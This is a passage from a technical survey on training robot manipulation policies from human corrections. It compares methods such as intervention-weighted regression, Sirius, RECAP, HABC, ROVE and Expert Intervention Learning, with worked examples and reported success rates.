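Both methods tie the fix to one base policy. Suppose the base policy aims 2 cm too high and the residual policy learns to lower the gripper by 2 cm. If engineers replace the base policy with one that aims correctly, the same residual makes the robot aim 2 cm too low. CR-DAgger's residual policy also takes the base policy's image features as input, and these may mean something different in a new base policy.

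Engineers therefore have to retrain the residual policy whenever they change the base policy. They may not need new corrections if they logged the observations and executed actions. They can run the new base policy on the recorded observations and subtract its actions from the executed ones to get new residual targets. For FlowDAgger, they can use the new model to recover the noise again. But the recordings show situations the old policy got into, and the new one may fail in different ones.

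## Cutting, labelling and weighting the recordings

A recording of a supervised attempt contains good actions, mistakes and human interventions. Behaviour cloning copies whatever actions it is given, so engineers first have to cut the recording into segments and decide how much weight to give each one.

### What each segment shows

The cuts are easy to make if the computer logged who had control at every step. Only the start of the pre-intervention segment takes judgement.

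| Segment | What it is evidence of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | How a person does the whole task from a normal start | Rarely shows how to recover |
| Autonomous | Behaviour the operator saw no need to stop | The operator may have been waiting or looking away |
| Pre-intervention | How the policy got into trouble | Some of the actions may have been fine |
| Intervention | How a person gets out of trouble | May include fumbling or a different strategy from the policy's |

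Action chunks can cross these boundaries. At 50 commands a second, a 50-action chunk that begins half a second before a takeover contains 25 of the policy's actions and 25 of the operator's. A policy that clones this chunk learns to make the mistake and then fix it. It seems safest to count such chunks as pre-intervention data.

### Why corrections get swamped

A dataset of 10,000 samples might have 2,000 from demonstrations, 7,000 from autonomous operation, 500 from just before interventions and 500 from the interventions themselves. If every sample is equally likely to be drawn, a training batch of 100 contains about five corrections and five samples of the behaviour they were meant to correct.

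Suppose the policy moved the gripper 3 cm left before the takeover and the operator moved it 1 cm right afterwards, in nearly identical camera images. A policy trained to minimise squared error on equal numbers of both actions will output their average, 1 cm left. A diffusion policy can represent both actions, but would still go left about half the time. As the policy improves, corrections also become a smaller share of the data, because interventions become rarer while autonomous data keeps accumulating.

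HG-DAgger avoids the problem by discarding all recordings of the policy's own actions. But *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) points out that this can greatly change the policy's behaviour. The retrained policy may then make new mistakes, and may no longer reach the states where the corrections would help.

### Intervention-weighted regression

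Mandlekar and colleagues' method, intervention-weighted regression (IWR), keeps the policy's data but draws half of each training batch from interventions and half from everything else. This is the same as cloning with each intervention sample multiplied by

α = |D_R| / |D_I|

where |D_I| is the number of intervention samples and |D_R| the number of other samples. In the example, α is 9,500 / 500, or 19.

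The reasoning is that many tasks have bottlenecks, such as pushing a pod into a coffee machine, where only a precise sequence of movements works. Policies usually fail at these points, so the takeovers show where the bottlenecks are and the corrections show how to get through them.

Mandlekar and colleagues also give a mathematical justification. They treat the operator as someone who edits the training distribution q to maximise

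E_q[log R] − KL(q ‖ p_π)

where R is the return, a measure of task success, and the KL term measures how far q has moved from the policy's own behaviour p_π. The KL term is a reason to keep autonomous data. The formula does not produce the 50% share, which they chose because it worked well on several datasets.

IWR was tested in simulation, with three rounds of corrections. On a task where the robot threads a rod through a ring, IWR raised success from 58.0% to 87.3%. HG-DAgger reached 75.3%, and training on the same mixed data with equal weights reached 74.7%. On the coffee task, averaged over three operators, IWR reached 87.5% and HG-DAgger 69.6%.

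Part of IWR's lead came from better recordings, because each method collected data with its own policies. When Mandlekar and colleagues trained on HG-DAgger's final threading dataset, IWR's sampling reached 87.3% and equal weights reached 80.0%. The gap was smaller on IWR's final dataset, where they reached 87.3% and 86.0%.

### Sirius

IWR still trains on the mistakes that led to each takeover. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, remove them in a system called Sirius, which gives each of the four segment classes its own weight:

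w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

Here P(c) is the share of class c in the dataset and P*(c) is the share it should have in training. Sirius sets P* to 50% for interventions and 0% for pre-intervention samples. Demonstrations keep their original share, and autonomous samples make up the rest.

| Segment | Samples | Equal weights | IWR | Sirius | Sirius weight per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2,000 | 20% | 10.5% | 20% | 1 |
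| Autonomous | 7,000 | 70% | 36.8% | 30% | 0.43 |
| Pre-intervention | 500 | 5% | 2.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Intervention | 500 | 5% | 50% | 50% | 10 |

The IWR column follows Liu and colleagues' description of the method, in which demonstrations share a pool with the policy's data. They protect the demonstrations because the policy's own data is poor in early rounds. In the gripper example, a policy would move 0.8 cm right if trained with IWR's weights and the full 1 cm if trained with Sirius's.

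The Sirius rule needs adjusting if demonstrations make up more than half of the dataset, which can happen in the first round, because the autonomous share would then be negative.

Liu and colleagues ran three rounds on two simulated tasks (fitting a nut over a column and hanging a tool) and two real ones (inserting gears and packing a coffee pod). Each round lasted until the new intervention samples equalled a third of the original demonstration samples. Unassisted success rose steadily over the rounds, and Sirius consistently beat IWR. Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher than the best existing methods in simulation and 27% higher on the real robot. The share of samples under human control also fell more with Sirius than with IWR.

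The real-robot result comes from one training run per method, 32 trials per task and one operator per task. The simulations used three training runs and 100 trials per saved policy, so their smaller gain is better supported.

Cloning Sirius's recordings with equal weights gave much worse policies than using Sirius's own weights. Using first-round data from the simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues also found that success fell when they treated pre-intervention samples as ordinary autonomous ones. Success was higher when interventions made up 50% of training than when their share was larger or smaller.

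### When storage runs out

A robot that works every day eventually produces more data than engineers want to store or train on. By the third round, Liu and colleagues had over 3,000 trajectories for the nut task and over 1,600 for the tool task. They capped storage at 500 trajectories and compared five rules for choosing which to discard first.

| Discard first | Reason for trying it |
|---|---|
| Trajectories with the fewest interventions | Keeps the most human corrections and difficult states |
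| Trajectories with the most interventions | Keeps smooth, successful runs |
| The oldest | Recent policies behave better |
| The newest | Early policies visited more varied states |
| A random selection | Keeps a balanced mixture |

Discarding the least-intervened trajectories was the only discarding rule that matched or beat keeping everything. It also halved the number of passes through the data needed to reach 90% success. But this rule keeps more data from early rounds, when interventions were common, and discards evidence of what the policy already does well. An engineer who uses it should probably store the original demonstrations separately.

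### DexHiL's sampling

DexHiL, Han and colleagues' system for an arm and a many-jointed hand, uses the Sirius formula and the same 50% share for interventions, but is stricter about which parts of a recording to keep. If an attempt needed several takeovers, it keeps only the part from the last takeover to the end of the task. Han and colleagues argue that attempts with repeated interventions contain inconsistent actions, which could make the policy switch back and forth between behaviours.

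This loses little on a ten-second task, but in a 600-second box-folding attempt with takeovers at 43 and 400 seconds, it would discard a good correction.

Han and colleagues report an average gain of 25% (in percentage points) over ordinary demonstrations. This gain combines the benefits of using corrections and of weighting them. The gain over corrections without the extra weight was 15 points for the tissue task and 45 for the soft toy. Each task had only 20 trials, so only the toy result is convincing.

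### Relabelling the mistake

Deleting the pre-intervention segment stops the policy from copying the mistake, but gives it no example of what to do instead. The operator could watch the recording and replace each faulty action. This is DAgger's labelling on a small scale. A two-second segment at 20 actions a second needs only 40 labels, but the operator still has to guess each one.

Preference training keeps the faulty action and makes the policy less likely to repeat it. Preference methods for language models usually compare a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Robots can rarely return to exactly the same state to try a second action, so Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, use a method that needs only a good or bad mark for each action. They mark the last ten actions before an intervention as bad and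 all others as good. They then compute

r = ln[π(a | o) / π_ref(a | o)]

where π_ref is the policy before retraining. Training maximises

λ_good · σ(r − z) for good actions, and λ_bad · σ(z − r) for bad ones.

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and z measures how far the new policy has drifted from the old one overall. If z is close to 0 and training halves the probability of a bad action, r falls from 0 to −0.69 and σ(z − r) rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Further reductions in the probability raise σ(z − r) by less and less, which limits how strongly training suppresses any one action.

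The two λ weights depend on the distance between the policy's current action and the recorded one. Good actions count more when the policy is far from them, and bad actions count more when the policy is close to them. Xia and colleagues don't penalise the gripper's open or closed state, because that state is often correct even when the arm is moving the wrong way.

In four simulated tasks with OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, preference training raised average success from 40.5% to 48.0%. Cloning the mixed data gave 39.0%, and weighting it in the style of Sirius gave 39.5%. On a real insertion task with 20 trials, preference training raised success from 65% to 85%, while cloning left it at 65%. Xia and colleagues think cloning failed because nothing kept the VLA close to what it had already learned. That can't be the whole explanation, since DexHiL also fine-tuned a VLA with weighted cloning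 and got good results. Still, their results show that class weights do not always help.

True pairs are possible if the policy keeps planning during a takeover. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, whose headset showed operators the policy's planned path, recorded these unexecuted "shadow" plans. Each plan starts from the same observation as the actions the robot then carried out under human control, so they used the plan as the bad example and those actions as the good one. They left out any plan that the operator accepted when handing back control. A very short takeover may fall between two scheduled plans and produce no pair.

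### Filtering the corrections

Sirius and IWR give every correction the same high weight, although some corrections are poor. In a study in the later journal version of *Robot Learning on the Job*, 12 people each gave 50 demonstrations and supervised 150 attempts at the simulated nut task. The policy's success rate ranged from 44.8% to 72.7%, depending on whose data it learned from. A policy trained on data from everyone did worse than one trained on the same amount of data from the best third of operators. Choosing or training operators carefully may therefore matter more than having many.

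The end of a correction often needs trimming because operators tend to keep control after the robot has recovered. This adds ordinary operation to the most heavily weighted class of data. *AutoIntervene* (2026) automatically returns control to the policy once the robot's state and the policy's proposed action are both within what the demonstrations cover. Over seven tasks and two rounds, this gave higher average success than letting operators decide when to return it.

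The direction of a correction also affects its value. *OHP-RL* (2026) changed the interventions on a sandbag-moving task so that they only steered the robot away from danger. This affected a method that imitates the operator's actions more than one that treats them as loose guidance. A good correction can also be hard to combine with the policy's behaviour. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that operators and trained policies sometimes used different workable strategies, such as grasping an object from the left or the right.

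A finer filter scores actions by their results, whether the human or the robot was in control. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a frame every half second from all the recordings of a task. It links consecutive frames, and it links frames from different recordings if they look alike from three cameras and the gripper is in the same state. It then finds the shortest route from each frame to a successful finish and converts its length into a progress score p between 0 and 1.

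For each one-second action chunk, let Δ be the change in p and d the largest dip below its starting value. The weight is

w = 1 + 0.5 · tanh(20Δ) if Δ > 0.002 and d ≤ 0.03, and otherwise 0.

A chunk that raises progress by 0.05 gets a weight of 1.38. A hesitation that raises it by 0.001 gets 0, and so does a chunk that ends with higher progress but dips by 0.04 on the way. Useful parts of failed attempts keep their weight. Backing out of a jam can count as progress if the shortest recorded route from the jam to a successful finish begins with that movement.

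On inserting a graphics card, the success rates over three rounds were 14%, 67% and 92%, compared with 8%, 17% and 63% when all samples had equal weight. Li and colleagues did not compare their weights with those of IWR or Sirius. The method depends on matching images correctly, but a jammed state can look like one that isn't jammed. Other methods, such as *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026), weight actions with a learned value function instead.

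### How far back the mistake goes

Liu and colleagues set their pre-intervention window at 15 actions because their robot made roughly that many in the about two seconds their operator took to react. For a robot with a different command rate, engineers should keep the two seconds and recalculate the number of actions. The box-folding robot takes 50 commands a second, so 15 actions would last only 0.3 seconds and most of the mistake would stay in the autonomous data.

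In the 10,000-sample dataset, a 15-action window implies about 33 interventions. If the mistakes began 30 actions before each takeover, another 500 faulty samples would be mixed in with the autonomous ones. They would make up about 2% of training under Sirius's weights, but they may be most of the training data for those particular situations.

A pre-intervention window that is too long discards good actions. In preference training it does more harm, because the policy learns to avoid them. A shorter window may therefore make sense there, although Xia and colleagues did not test other lengths. When Li and colleagues scored chunks by progress on a part-assembly task, the average weight of pre-intervention chunks was 42% of that of normal ones, so a fixed cut probably removes some useful behaviour.

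How much of a recording to remove depends on the failure. A short window suits a dropped object, but repeated failed grasps may need a longer one, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers often follow a stall. If operators use a headset to take over before an error happens, there may be nothing to remove. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses a progress model to find the faulty stretch in each recording. Without this step and the value correction that depends on it, success on an insertion task fell from 90% to 60%.

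It takes less work to replay a few dozen interventions, mark the first clearly wrong action in each, and set separate windows for sudden errors and stalls.

### When corrections count too much

With a 50% share, a small set of corrections is repeated many times in training. If training makes 200,000 draws from the example dataset under Sirius's weights, it uses each intervention sample about 200 times, each demonstration sample 20 times and each autonomous sample 9 times. The policy may memorise the lighting and object positions in those 33 interventions. A standard measure of effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², falls from 10,000 to about 1,900.

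The weight also rises as interventions become rarer. When interventions make up 5% of the data, each intervention sample has a weight of 10. At 1%, the weight is 50, even though the policy needs the least correction at that point.

Overweighting can also make needless backtracking more common. Suppose 100 samples show a hanger near a collar, in views too similar for the policy to tell apart. In 90 autonomous samples the robot pushes forward, and in 10 intervention samples the operator pulls back. With equal weights, the policy learns to pull back 10% of the time. With Sirius's weights of 0.43 for the autonomous samples and 10 for the intervention samples, this rises to 72%. None of these studies measured needless recoveries at different weights, so the size of the effect on real robots is unknown.

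Engineers can limit both problems by capping the weight of any one sample. In the example, a cap of 5 would reduce the intervention share to 25%, the same share Xia and colleagues use. Engineers can also keep some interventions out of training and compare the policy's error on these with its error on the training interventions. If the training error keeps falling while the held-out error rises, the policy is memorising the corrections, and the weight should come down.

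## Training on corrections and the robot's own attempts together

Weighting and filtering change which actions a policy copies, but a cloned policy can still only be about as good as the people it copies. Operators are often slower than the robot could be, and Teegavarapu and colleagues found that some of the operators' takeovers make things worse. Good policies are also hard to correct, as Amin and colleagues found when their policy for folding T-shirts and shorts approached the speed of the people who had demonstrated the task.

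Reinforcement learning makes the robot's own attempts useful even when they fail, and it can train a policy to complete a task faster than any operator has demonstrated.

### Reward, value and advantage

A reward is a score for each time step. Suppose the robot gets −1 for every step until it finishes folding a shirt. The total reward from any moment onwards is then minus the number of steps it still needs, so a policy that maximises the total finishes as soon as it can. The value function V(o) predicts this total from the current observation. The advantage of the next N steps is

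A = (rewards over those N steps) + V(o after them) − V(o before them)

If V is −100, the value function predicts 100 more steps. Ten steps later, the robot has collected a reward of −10. If V is now −80, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = +10, because the predicted number of remaining steps fell by 20 in only ten steps. If the robot has crumpled a sleeve and V is −120, the advantage is −10 − 120 + 100 = −30. The advantage distinguishes the good movement from the bad one even if both attempts end with a folded shirt.

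### HIL-SERL: one task at a time

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate small policy for each task while the robot practised it. Their method, HIL-SERL, works as follows:

1. Engineers train an image classifier to recognise a finished task. It gives a positive reward on success and nothing before that.
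2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck.
4. The computer keeps demonstrations and corrections in one store, and everything from practice, including the corrections, in another. Each training batch draws half its samples from each store.

Training moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's next action, and γ is slightly below 1, so that later success counts for less. The policy then learns to choose actions with a high Q. Because it doesn't have to copy the operator, it can drop the operator's slow habits.

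On 12 tasks, such as inserting a memory card and threading a belt around pulleys, every HIL-SERL policy succeeded in all 100 test trials. Most policies took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, and the one for the belt took 6. For ten of these tasks, Luo and colleagues also trained policies with HG-DAgger, using the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions. Their success rates averaged 54%. Across the tasks, the imitation policies took an average of 9.6 seconds and the HIL-SERL policies took 5.4.

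Corrections were essential for the harder tasks. When Luo and colleagues removed them and supplied 200 demonstrations instead, success fell to 48% on the memory card task and 0% on fitting a car dashboard panel. But they warn against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success, especially early in training, because these make the value function's estimates too high.

### RECAP: telling the policy which actions were good

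HIL-SERL's longest task took about 14 seconds. Amin and colleagues wanted to train a whole VLA on jobs that last several minutes. Their method is called RECAP, and π*0.6 is the VLA they trained with it. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the reward at each step is

- 0 at the last step of a success,
- −C at the last step of a failure, where C is a large constant,
- −1 at every other step.

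A successful attempt therefore scores better the sooner it ends, and a failed one always scores badly. Amin and colleagues scale the totals by the length of the longest attempt at each task, so that values run from −1 to 0 and tasks of different lengths are comparable.

The value function is a smaller vision-language model that reads the camera images and the instruction. It divides the range of values into 201 bins and outputs a probability for each one. Training raises the probability of the bin that matches what actually happened in the recording. The value is then the average over the bins:

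V(o) = Σ p(b | o) · v(b)

where v(b) is the value that bin b stands for. If the model gives a 90% chance to a quick finish worth −0.1 and a 10% chance to a failure worth −1, V is −0.19. For a 600-second box attempt at 50 steps a second, evenly spaced bins would each cover three seconds.

After each round, the engineers use the value function to calculate the advantage of the recorded actions, looking 50 steps (one second) ahead. They label actions above a threshold "positive" and the rest "negative". Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10%.

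The label goes into the VLA's text input as "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", just before the model produces its actions. The policy then trains by ordinary imitation on all the data, including mistakes, so it learns both kinds of action. At deployment, the input always contains "Advantage: positive", and the robot doesn't need the value function.

An example shows what the label changes. Suppose that in recordings of two cardboard sheets stuck together, the next action was to separate them 20% of the time and to carry on regardless 80% of the time. Suppose also that 90% of the separations got a positive label, compared with 20% of the other actions. Ordinary cloning would separate the sheets 20% of the time. With the positive label, the policy does so with probability

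0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 53%.

Amin and colleagues can push this further because they leave out the label for a random 30% of training examples, so the model also learns the unlabelled mixture. They can then sample from

π̂(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) · [π(a | positive, o) / π(a | o)]^β

where β = 1 gives the 53% above and β = 2 gives 84%. High values of β can make the robot's movements too aggressive, so they rely mainly on the threshold and use moderate values of β where these help.

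### Marking every correction positive

RECAP gives every action in an operator's correction the positive label, whatever its advantage. The value function could have labelled these actions too, but Amin and colleagues chose to treat them as expert behaviour, as DAgger does.

In the earlier version of their paper, they call this choice reasonable if operators always give good corrections, but say that even experts cannot guarantee this. In the conference version, they list the labelling of interventions among the design choices that worked in practice but may not be the best ones, and they did not test alternatives.

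Under this rule, the policy learns to reproduce even a fumbled correction that wastes ten seconds as good behaviour, although the correction would earn a low advantage under RECAP's reward. But the rule may protect useful corrections, because a value function trained on few recoveries could wrongly mark the operator's first careful movements as bad.

### What RECAP achieved

For box assembly, each of two rounds added 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with interventions. Espresso making used a single round, with 414 autonomous attempts and 429 with corrections. On espresso and on folding varied laundry, throughput (successful tasks per hour) more than doubled and the failure rate roughly halved. The baseline was the same VLA fine-tuned on demonstrations, so the gain comes from the data collected on the robot. Success was above 90% on every main task except varied laundry. Box-assembly throughput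 dropped after the first round, then rose sharply after the second, and most of the remaining failures were timeouts.

The robot's own attempts can be enough to improve the policy. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without any corrections raised throughput by 50%. In another experiment, the policy often folded a shirt with the collar facing the wrong way, and two rounds of 600 attempts brought its success rate to 97%. Amin and colleagues say the collar experiment used only autonomous data, although the appendix to the earlier version of their paper lists 658 correction episodes among the data collected for it.

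They also compared RECAP with two standard ways of using the same data on T-shirts and shorts:

- **Advantage-weighted regression (AWR)** clones every action but gives more weight to those with a high advantage. Its success rate was reasonable, but the policy was much slower. AWR largely ignores the low-advantage data, while RECAP uses it as examples of what "negative" means.
- **Proximal policy optimisation (PPO)** directly raises the probability of actions with a high advantage, in small steps. This is awkward for VLAs that produce actions from noise, because their action probabilities are hard to calculate. Amin and colleagues had to keep the steps very small for stable training, and the policy performed poorly.

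Both comparison methods had a slight advantage because they trained on data that RECAP's better policies had helped collect. But the comparison covered only one task, and the team that developed RECAP also set up the other two methods.

Training only on demonstrations and corrections, without the autonomous attempts, also lowered performance on this task. This result fits the argument for reinforcement learning, but it is a weak test of corrections because the two training rounds for T-shirts and shorts reportedly included no corrections. Amin and colleagues say that the relative value of corrections and autonomous data depends on the task, and that using both generally worked best.

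*SimPT* (2026) points out that RECAP also calculates its labels from the same recordings that trained the value function. Suppose the value function has memorised an attempt and predicts exactly how many steps remain at every point. If 500 steps remain, V is −500. Fifty steps later V is −450, and the advantage is −50 − 450 + 500 = 0. The advantage is zero throughout the attempt, so the labels no longer separate good actions from bad ones. Amin and colleagues add web data to the value function's training to reduce overfitting. In *SimPT*'s experiments, refining the label calculation improved performance on inserting a real network cable, and the new policy solved all 18 of the test scenarios that standard RECAP had solved.

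### Who gets credit for a rescued attempt

In the box-folding example, the policy finished the box after the operator separated two stuck sheets, so the attempt counts as a success. A value function trained on it learns that holding two stuck sheets leads to a finished box, which is true only when somebody is there to separate them. With RECAP's reward, the mistake appears to delay the finished box by only the 15 seconds between picking up the sheets and the end of the takeover, although without help the whole attempt might have failed. Labelling the correction as positive doesn't solve this, because the error is in the value of the states before the takeover.

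Conversely, if the operator fixes the sheets and the policy later tears the box, labeling the whole attempt a failure marks a good correction as bad.

*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* handles both cases with a method called HABC, which gives the outcome label only to the policy's actions after the last intervention. In the box example, these are the steps after the operator returned control at 55 seconds. The policy's earlier actions and the correction get no outcome label, but HABC uses the correction for imitation. If nobody intervened, the whole attempt gets the label.

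HABC then trains two value functions. One estimates p, the probability that the policy will succeed from the current state, using the labelled successes and failures. The other estimates the number of steps left, using only successful recordings, including successful interventions. At each step, A_v is the change in the estimated chance of success (on a log-odds scale), and A_e is the advantage in speed. The weight of an action from a successful autonomous segment is

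g = 1 + tanh[(1 − p) · A_v + p · A_e]

which always lies between 0 and 2. Take an action that improves the chance of success but wastes time, with A_v = 1 and A_e = −0.5. If success is unlikely (p = 0.2), the weight is 1.60. If success is already likely (p = 0.9), the weight falls to 0.66, because speed now matters more. Actions from failed autonomous segments get a weight of 0.

The HABC experiments used a two-armed robot and started from 200 demonstrations per task. Each round added 100 attempts, and the operator rescued about half of those that were failing. All the methods in the middle column had the same training budget, and each policy had 50 test trials.

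| Task | Demonstrations only | HABC, equal budget | HABC, best policy after more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a pouch and zip it | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Open a paper bag and insert a bottle | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Fill a snack bag and pull it closed | 12% | 22% | 38% |

HABC had the highest success rate on every task in the equal-budget comparison. Imitating an even mix of demonstrations and corrections did worse than imitating demonstrations alone on two of the three tasks. The final column is less informative about the method, because the other methods did not get the extra rounds and picking the best of several tested policies tends to overstate the result. The comparison also included a method based on RECAP, but that method discarded low-advantage actions and had no text label, so the comparison doesn't show whether HABC is better than RECAP itself.

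The other half of the failing attempts, which nobody rescued, probably mattered a great deal. When operators took over in these experiments, they finished the task themselves, so there was no later autonomous segment to label. If they had rescued every failing attempt, there would have been almost no failures from which to estimate p. Engineers who use HABC's rule should therefore let some attempts fail where this is safe.

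HABC gives the faulty segment no credit, while *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* lowers the segment's value. Its method, PACT, builds on HIL-SERL. At the moment of takeover, PACT compares the Q of the action the policy would have taken with the Q of the operator's action. It assumes that the operator's action is better at that moment, so the operator's Q should be higher. If the operator's Q is 0.6 and the policy's is 0.8, PACT subtracts up to 0.2 from the training targets for the faulty segment, with the largest reduction at the end, where the evidence of a mistake is strongest. Over five tasks, average success rose from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT, and the intervention rate during training fell from 47.1% to 32.3% of steps.

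### ROVE: when the correction starts badly

That assumption is doubtful for humanoids. *ROVE* (2026) describes takeovers on a humanoid with many-jointed hands, whose operator wears a headset and a motion-capture suit. A supervisor pauses the policy, the operator tries to match the robot's pose, and the supervisor hands over control. Even skilled operators often begin by hesitating or pulling the hands back. They can't feel what the robot touches, and its body doesn't move quite like theirs.

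ROVE therefore splits each rescued attempt into the autonomous segment, an adaptation stage in which the operator gets used to the robot, and the recovery. The reward is −1 per step, as in RECAP, with a penalty of −500 at the end of the adaptation stage. The value function then treats everything before that point, including the operator's fumbling, as leading to a failure.

Averaging over such mixed data would make many states look worse than they are, because a state may be recoverable even if many recorded attempts from it went badly. ROVE's value function therefore gives results above its estimate a weight of 0.7 in training and results below it 0.3. If half the recordings from a state are worth −100 and half −300, the ordinary average is −200, while this weighting gives −160. The value function is also trained on 180 videos per task of people doing the task by hand, half of them failures.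 It can use these videos because it scores situations and doesn't need the robot's actions as input.

The policy then gets positive and negative labels, much as in RECAP, but the operator's actions are labeled positive only if they meet the same standard as any others. Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% at wiping marks off a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger, which imitated the same kind of interventions, did worse than the original policy on both tasks and often hesitated. This is the clearest evidence among these studies that imitating corrections can make a policy worse.

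On the whiteboard task, the ROVE paper also varied the critic horizon (the number of steps that the value function and the advantage look ahead) and the timing of the penalty.

| Critic horizon | Penalty | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | End of the adaptation stage | 80% |
| 50 steps | End of the adaptation stage | 65% |
| 50 steps | Start of the takeover | 50% |

With a longer horizon, a successful recovery can mask the short mistake that came before it. An early penalty makes the operator's hesitation look like part of a successful recovery, and an optimistic value function may then overestimate the value of that hesitation. A late penalty is safer because it only loses some useful recovery data. The last row also uses the longer horizon, so the effect of moving the penalty is the drop from 65% to 50%. The settings had 16, 13 and 10 successes in 20 trials each, so chance could explain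 much of the difference.

### What each method assumes about the operator

| Method | Assumption about corrections | Effect of a clumsy correction |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | They are right | The policy copies it |
| HIL-SERL | They are useful experience that the policy can improve on | Training can move away from it, but a long rescue may inflate the values |
| RECAP | They are better than the robot's typical actions | The policy learns it as an example of "positive" |
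| HABC | They are worth copying at first, and the value functions can judge them later | The policy copies it early on, and it may lose weight later |
| ROVE | They are poor at the start and variable afterwards | It can get a negative label |

RECAP's assumption seems reasonable for robot arms with simple grippers. In later rounds, the weights that HABC's value functions assigned to the operators' actions averaged 1.0, 1.1 and 0.95 on the three tasks, compared with 0.76, 0.68 and 0.86 for the robot's own successful segments. The corrections were therefore better than the robot's typical successful behaviour, though individual corrections varied.

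Assuming that every correction is good is riskier for humanoids, but engineers still do it. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) describes a humanoid for shops that uses RECAP and marks every correction positive. *ROVE* reports a higher average success rate than a version of RECAP that marked all the operator's actions after the adaptation stage as positive. The two methods also trained their value functions differently, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the labels.

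A correction can also be good in some respects and poor in others. An operator inserting a plug may line it up precisely from side to side but push it in at a different speed each time. *BEE* (2026) trains a model to predict how an operator would correct the VLA's proposed action and how consistent the correction would be in each direction of movement. The policy has to stay close to the operator's corrections in directions where they are consistent and can deviate more where they vary. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) makes a similar adjustment for each state, based on how uncertain the operator is.

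Before training, engineers who use RECAP can test its rule of labelling every correction positive. They can run the value function over their own corrections and count how many would have earned a positive label without the rule. If the share is no higher than for the robot's own actions, they can watch some of the low-scoring corrections to find out why. The operators may have been struggling with the controls, in which case labelling every correction positive is probably a mistake, or they may have made good recoveries that the value function scored too low.

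## Learning from the fact that someone intervened

An operator may be right to intervene even if the correction is poor, because noticing a mistake is often easier than fixing it well, especially through a glove or a headset. On some robots the operator can't make a correction because the only control is an emergency stop. In these cases the timing of an intervention may be more informative than the actions that follow it, and several methods train directly on that timing.

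### Expert Intervention Learning

Like MILE, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) by Spencer and colleagues treats the lack of an intervention as approval. EIL assumes that the operator takes over only when the robot falls short of the operator's standard of "good enough". It turns this assumption into constraints on a learned function Q(s, a), where a higher score means a worse action a in state s.

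| What happened | What it implies | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The operator did not intervene | The state and action were good enough | Q(s, a) ≤ B |
| The operator intervened shortly afterwards | The robot was already in trouble | Q(s, a) > B |
| The operator chose action a during an intervention | Action a was better than any alternative a′ | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) |

The threshold B is arbitrary, and Spencer and colleagues set it to 0. The robot always picks the action with the lowest score. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the paper, points out that Q separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones but doesn't predict the total cost of what follows, so it isn't a value function in the usual sense.

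Training penalises violations of the three constraints in proportion to their size:

max(0, Q(s, a) − B), max(0, B − Q(s, a)) and λ · Σ max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))

where λ sets how much the operator's own actions count. If an action just before a takeover scores −0.3, the loss is 0.3 and training pushes the score up. If an action that nobody objected to scores 0.4, the loss is 0.4 and training pushes the score down. As written, the loss is also zero if every action scores exactly B, so a practical version probably needs a margin.

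HG-DAgger in effect uses only the third constraint. A policy can satisfy that constraint perfectly and still keep getting into trouble, because it never learns that the states before the takeover were bad. The first two constraints need no human actions, so EIL can also learn from an emergency stop alone. EIL's guarantee is that the best policy from all the rounds has a loss close to the lowest that any single Q could have achieved on the collected data. This guarantee concerns staying within the operator's standard, which may not be enough to complete the task.

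In the main experiment, a one-tenth-scale car had to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything. A person supervised it, and the computer labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad.

| Method | Operator samples before the policy reliably avoided collisions | All samples | Jerkiness of the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Not achieved with 1,680 | 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
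| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |

EIL needed about one minute of human driving. HG-DAgger needed less, but its final policy weaved from side to side, probably because most of its data consisted of abrupt recoveries. EIL also learned from the smooth driving that nobody had interrupted. In simulation, EIL needed the fewest samples of all the methods. The car's Q-function was a weighted sum of four hand-designed features and a constant, so EIL had only five numbers to learn. A policy that works from camera images would presumably need far more than a minute of corrections.

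EIL depends on a consistent operator. In a simulated racing game, Spencer and colleagues used a programmed operator that often scored similar-looking situations very differently. With this operator, EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

### RLIF: a penalty for needing help

EIL still copies the operator's actions when it has them, so it can learn last-moment rescues from late corrections, as with Zhu and colleagues' drifting car. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) replace copying with reinforcement learning from intervention feedback.

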